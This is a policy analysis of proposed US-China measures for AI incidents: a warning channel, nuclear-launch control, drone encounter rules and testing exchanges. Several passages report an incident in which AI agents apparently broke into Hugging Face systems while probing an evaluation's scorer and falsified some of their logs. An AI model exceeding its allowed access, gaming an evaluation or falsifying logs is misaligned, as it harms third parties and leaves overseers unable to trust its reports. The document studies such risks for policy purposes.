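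Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different definitions of an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The table applies their definitions to the three cases.

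| Definition | Hugging Face | Australian portal | Ship report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country | Covered, although both companies were American | Not covered, because Australia is neither country | Not covered |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not covered | Unclear | Not covered, because officials caught the error |
| Research accident or deliberate AI attack | Covered | Covered if the agent was part of a test | Not covered |

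None of the three definitions covers the ship report, which came closest to a military clash. A government is unlikely to announce that it is about to board a ship, but it might first use the channel to ask about the cargo if it doubted its own intelligence.

If the threshold were low, officials might receive so many notices that they stopped treating them as urgent. For example, if agents strayed into other people's systems 1,000 times a year (an invented figure), officials would handle almost three notices a day. Governments could reserve urgent warnings for a short list, such as intrusions into military networks, hospitals and power grids, and discuss the rest at regular meetings. Sisson thinks any incident that affects nuclear command systems should be reported to both leaders quickly.

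#### Who would send it, and how soon?

A private company will often be the first to know that its agent has misbehaved. Triolo therefore thinks both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could then send the warnings. The White House text on the channel named no office to run it, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

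Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on the US-China military maritime talks. It would agree on definitions, share routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents. Subgroups would include technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists, on both the military and civilian sides. Godek and Elmgren think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks are an imperfect model because China suspended them for a time.

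The Hugging Face case shows how hard it would be to set a deadline for warning a rival. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it, the attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If a rule had then given OpenAI 12 hours to tell its government, and the government another 12 hours to tell its rival, the warning would have gone out on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

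If the target had been a Chinese platform, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American servers days before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. The victim's government should therefore be able to start the exchange by asking whether the agents belong to someone in the other country and whether that country can stop them. A deadline for answering would be more useful than a deadline for admitting responsibility. The other government could have perhaps six hours to reply, if only to say that it is looking into the matter, and could give a fuller account a few days later.

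#### Why might a government stay silent?

Sometimes the government won't know about the incident. When it does, a warning may embarrass a leading company, invite demands for compensation or expose a secret programme. A victim may also stay silent, because complaining would reveal which intrusions it can detect.

A simple calculation shows when a warning is worth sending. Let h be the chance that the rival would trace the incident without help, A the damage if it then assumes a deliberate attack, E the cost of admitting the incident, and d the chance that the rival disbelieves the warning and assumes an attack anyway. Silence costs hA on average, and a warning costs E + dA. The government does better by warning when

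h > d + E/A

If E = 2, A = 10 and the rival is certain to believe the warning, h has to exceed 0.2. If the rival is equally likely to believe or disbelieve it, h has to exceed 0.7. Governments would then report incidents that the rival was about to trace anyway and conceal the others. They could lower E by keeping notices short and confidential, as the American and Soviet navies did with their yearly reviews. Triolo also thinks that how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

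A commentary in War on the Rocks notes that China rarely uses its existing crisis links during a crisis. *A Crisis in Communication*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes a case in which China's defence ministry explained an unanswered American call by saying that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". RSIS attributes such failures partly to different ideas of what crisis communication is for. Americans see it as a way to prevent escalation, while Chinese officials apparently expect political conditions to be right before they talk. Technical staff with standing permission to answer may find it easier to do so than a minister would.

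#### Why might a rival disbelieve it?

A government that attacked on purpose could also claim that an AI agent had escaped. Even honest reassurance can fail. Swaine's *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

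The true explanation for an AI incident may also sound like a poor excuse. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A Chinese official who received that explanation during a dispute over Taiwan might reasonably doubt it. Sharing logs might not resolve the doubt, because the agents had falsified some of them and a government could unknowingly pass on false evidence.

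The most useful notices would contain facts the recipient can check on its own network, such as the addresses the agents used and when their activity would stop. If the traffic stopped on schedule, the recipient would know that the sender could control the agents, but not whether the intrusion was accidental. A history of accurate notices about minor incidents would probably do more to make the sender believable.

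### Human control over nuclear launch

Biden and Xi's 2024 promise fails only the visibility test, and that failure matters little in peacetime because the promise is close to self-enforcing. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Lonergan also worries about the advice leaders receive. She cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A promise to keep AI out of such advice would be harder to honour, because armed forces want faster analysis and a rival could not see whether they were using it.

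Péczeli proposes another pledge, not to launch cyber operations against other states' nuclear forces or command systems. An intrusion during a crisis might convince a government that it was about to lose control of its weapons and should use them first. But spies want access to these systems in peacetime, and the victim may be unable to tell an intruder who is reading messages from one who is preparing to block them. Péczeli accepts that compliance would be difficult to verify and suggests deterring violations by threatening to respond in kind. That response would be an attack on a nuclear command system, so it could cause the crisis the pledge was meant to prevent. States could also add backups and stronger defences to their own systems without an agreement.

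Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that rivals might find more room to cooperate where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on other AI or nuclear issues. This is the starting idea of a new research project at the University of Pennsylvania, not yet a finding. CNAS (2026) similarly considers military AI the most tractable subject for US-China talks because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation.

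### Encounter rules and markings for unmanned craft

Under encounter rules, each navy or air force would tell the other how its unmanned craft will behave nearby, such as how far away they will stay. Horowitz and Scharre modeled these rules on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the other side's crews would see breaches as easily as they do under that agreement.

Like the existing US-China rules, they would not settle the dispute over American surveillance near China's coast. Armed forces may also take more risks with uncrewed craft. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it a few days later.

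A light or radio signal could show that a vessel was steering itself, so that nearby captains would not expect it to understand an improvised message. But they could not check whether the signal was true. A commander might mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous to make others keep their distance, or to blame a deliberate collision on software. In wartime the signal would help an enemy choose which craft to confuse or jam, so navies would probably switch it off.

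Vaynman and Volpe propose a more ambitious measure in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They want a cartel of leading states and companies to enforce standards that make military AI look different from civilian AI, using distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as gaining access to government contracts and avoiding exclusion from profitable markets. The standards would address the difficulty of telling military and civilian AI apart, which makes AI hard to regulate. However, a government could hide a weapon by buying civilian hardware for it, unless the cartel also controlled the main suppliers.

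Some rules for satellites pass the tests more easily. Satellites in high orbits watch for missile launches, and a rival that damaged one could appear to be preparing a nuclear attack. Péczeli describes a proposal from Carnegie researchers that would keep the participants' satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's high-altitude satellites. A craft closing at 100 metres a second, for example, would need almost two hours to cover that distance, giving the other side time to ask what was happening. Both sides can track objects in orbit, so they could see a violation without inspections. They would have to stop examining each other's high-altitude satellites up close, which their intelligence agencies might resist.

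### Exchange of testing practice

The two governments could compare how they test advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, who travelled to China to discuss the subject, consider loss of control over AI a risk that both countries share (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). Each government has its own reason to test its models well, because a model that escapes control may harm its owner first.

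However, useful test results can also help a rival build better models. The article *MAD problem* quotes Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who says it is hard to distinguish data for monitoring safety from information important to AI development. The article suggests that the two countries could agree on common measures of dangerous behaviour without sharing their findings. Elmgren adds that governments reading the same technical papers may reach similar conclusions and write sensible rules in parallel.

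Withholding the results protects secrets, but neither side can then tell whether the other ran the tests or acted on them. An agreement on methods could still improve safety if both governments wanted to use them, but it would give neither much reason to relax its own defences. Some methods should also stay private, since a developer who knows exactly how a test works can train a model to pass it, and a detailed test for biological danger may help someone create that danger.

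### Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups

Each government would restrain its own companies, for example by requiring them to protect model weights and screen customers, and would gain from the other's restraint. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, thinks the main danger from very advanced AI may be that individuals and small groups could build biological, chemical or radiological weapons. A terrorist group with such a weapon could threaten either country, so both have an interest in preventing this, much as the superpowers shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Arab48 reports that Bessent included cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks the two countries had discussed before their September summit.

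Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, emphasise that an AI laboratory's decision about whether and how to release an advanced model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction, and that laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. An agreement between governments would therefore have little effect unless it also changed what laboratories release.

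A company may want to publish its model weights because free models attract users and weaken competitors. Its government may welcome this for the same reasons, so one country could lose more than the other if both restricted releases. Outsiders can see an open release almost immediately, though too late to undo it, while a theft may stay hidden for months.

The line between states and non-state groups may also be unclear. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool against about thirty targets and broke into roughly four. A government that works with such groups would have reason to define "non-state" narrowly. Cooperation may therefore be easier on biological weapons than on hacking. Both governments use hacking tools themselves, and an epidemic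 could spread to either country.

### Dodge and Hochberg's case against agreements

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would exploit any agreement on AI. In their view, American courts and officials would enforce the rules on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies could ignore them. China also trails in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to catch up. They compare such cheating with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also think meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a hacking campaign.

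They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled staff. They cite independent estimates that the Western lead in these areas could last five to ten years, and think good policy could stretch it to ten. But they also give evidence that the existing restrictions are being evaded. Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and a review of Chinese public tenders found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

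Their argument is strongest against limits on AI development, where hidden cheating could bring a large military gain. It is weaker against an incident channel. If China stayed silent while the United States reported its accidents, Washington would notice and could stop reporting, without having given up any weapon or research in the meantime. The United States would probably disclose more, since its companies and press already publish a lot. For the same reason, a short notice might add little to what China could read anyway. OpenAI and METR, for example, both published reports on the Hugging Face attack.

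Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join an AI agreement only if it sees a comparative advantage. Their evidence comes mainly from trade, where China could gain at its partners' expense, but China can avoid an accidental war without losing out. Their warning applies more to exchanges of testing data and to talks in which China might demand chips in return for cooperation. Still, export controls and an incident channel can coexist, and the United States has pursued both in 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also wants practical cooperation alongside competition, although one scholar's support does not show what Chinese leaders would do.

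### The weapons stay in service

People who want a treaty object that these measures don't restrict the weapons themselves. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) reports that in November 2026 UN Secretary-General Guterres called autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and said states must ban them. A hotline would not help someone killed by an autonomous weapon that worked as intended.

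This objection is correct about what the measures can achieve. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates governance, which tries to make AI-powered military crises less likely, from preparedness, which limits the harm if one occurs. An incident channel is mostly a preparedness measure. Armed forces can also keep expanding while diplomats talk. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September.

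Governments could use modest talks as an excuse to avoid a treaty, and Lonergan warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. But abandoning the talks would not make the United States or Russia accept a ban. Supporters of a treaty can keep pressing for limits while governments work on preventing accidents, as long as nobody claims that a warning hotline limits weapons.

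### A race with a decisive prize

Some people think the two countries share no interest in restraint because the first to build a sufficiently advanced AI will dominate the other. Frudd quotes Trump's version, "whoever wins SI wins." But Bessent treats the race as separate from the agreement on military operations.

An example with invented numbers supports this distinction. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, with a 10 per cent chance that an accidental war destroys it before either wins. Each can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45. A measure that halves the risk raises this to 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 for both, even though only one will win. But if the measure also cut one rival's chance of winning from 50 to 47 per cent, that rival could expect only 0.95 × 47 ≈ 44.7 and would refuse. Such rivals might therefore accept a warning line, which slows neither of them, but reject even a small limit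 on training.

Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would be so decisive. A country with much better AI still could not be sure of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from outside networks. The rival could retaliate, so the leading country could not safely invade. His argument assumes that the rival keeps its nuclear forces well protected.

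Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a government might attack because it fears its rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, even if no such breakthrough is possible. The rival could use an incident channel to deny being close, but it would have to reveal how far its research had progressed to make the denial convincing.
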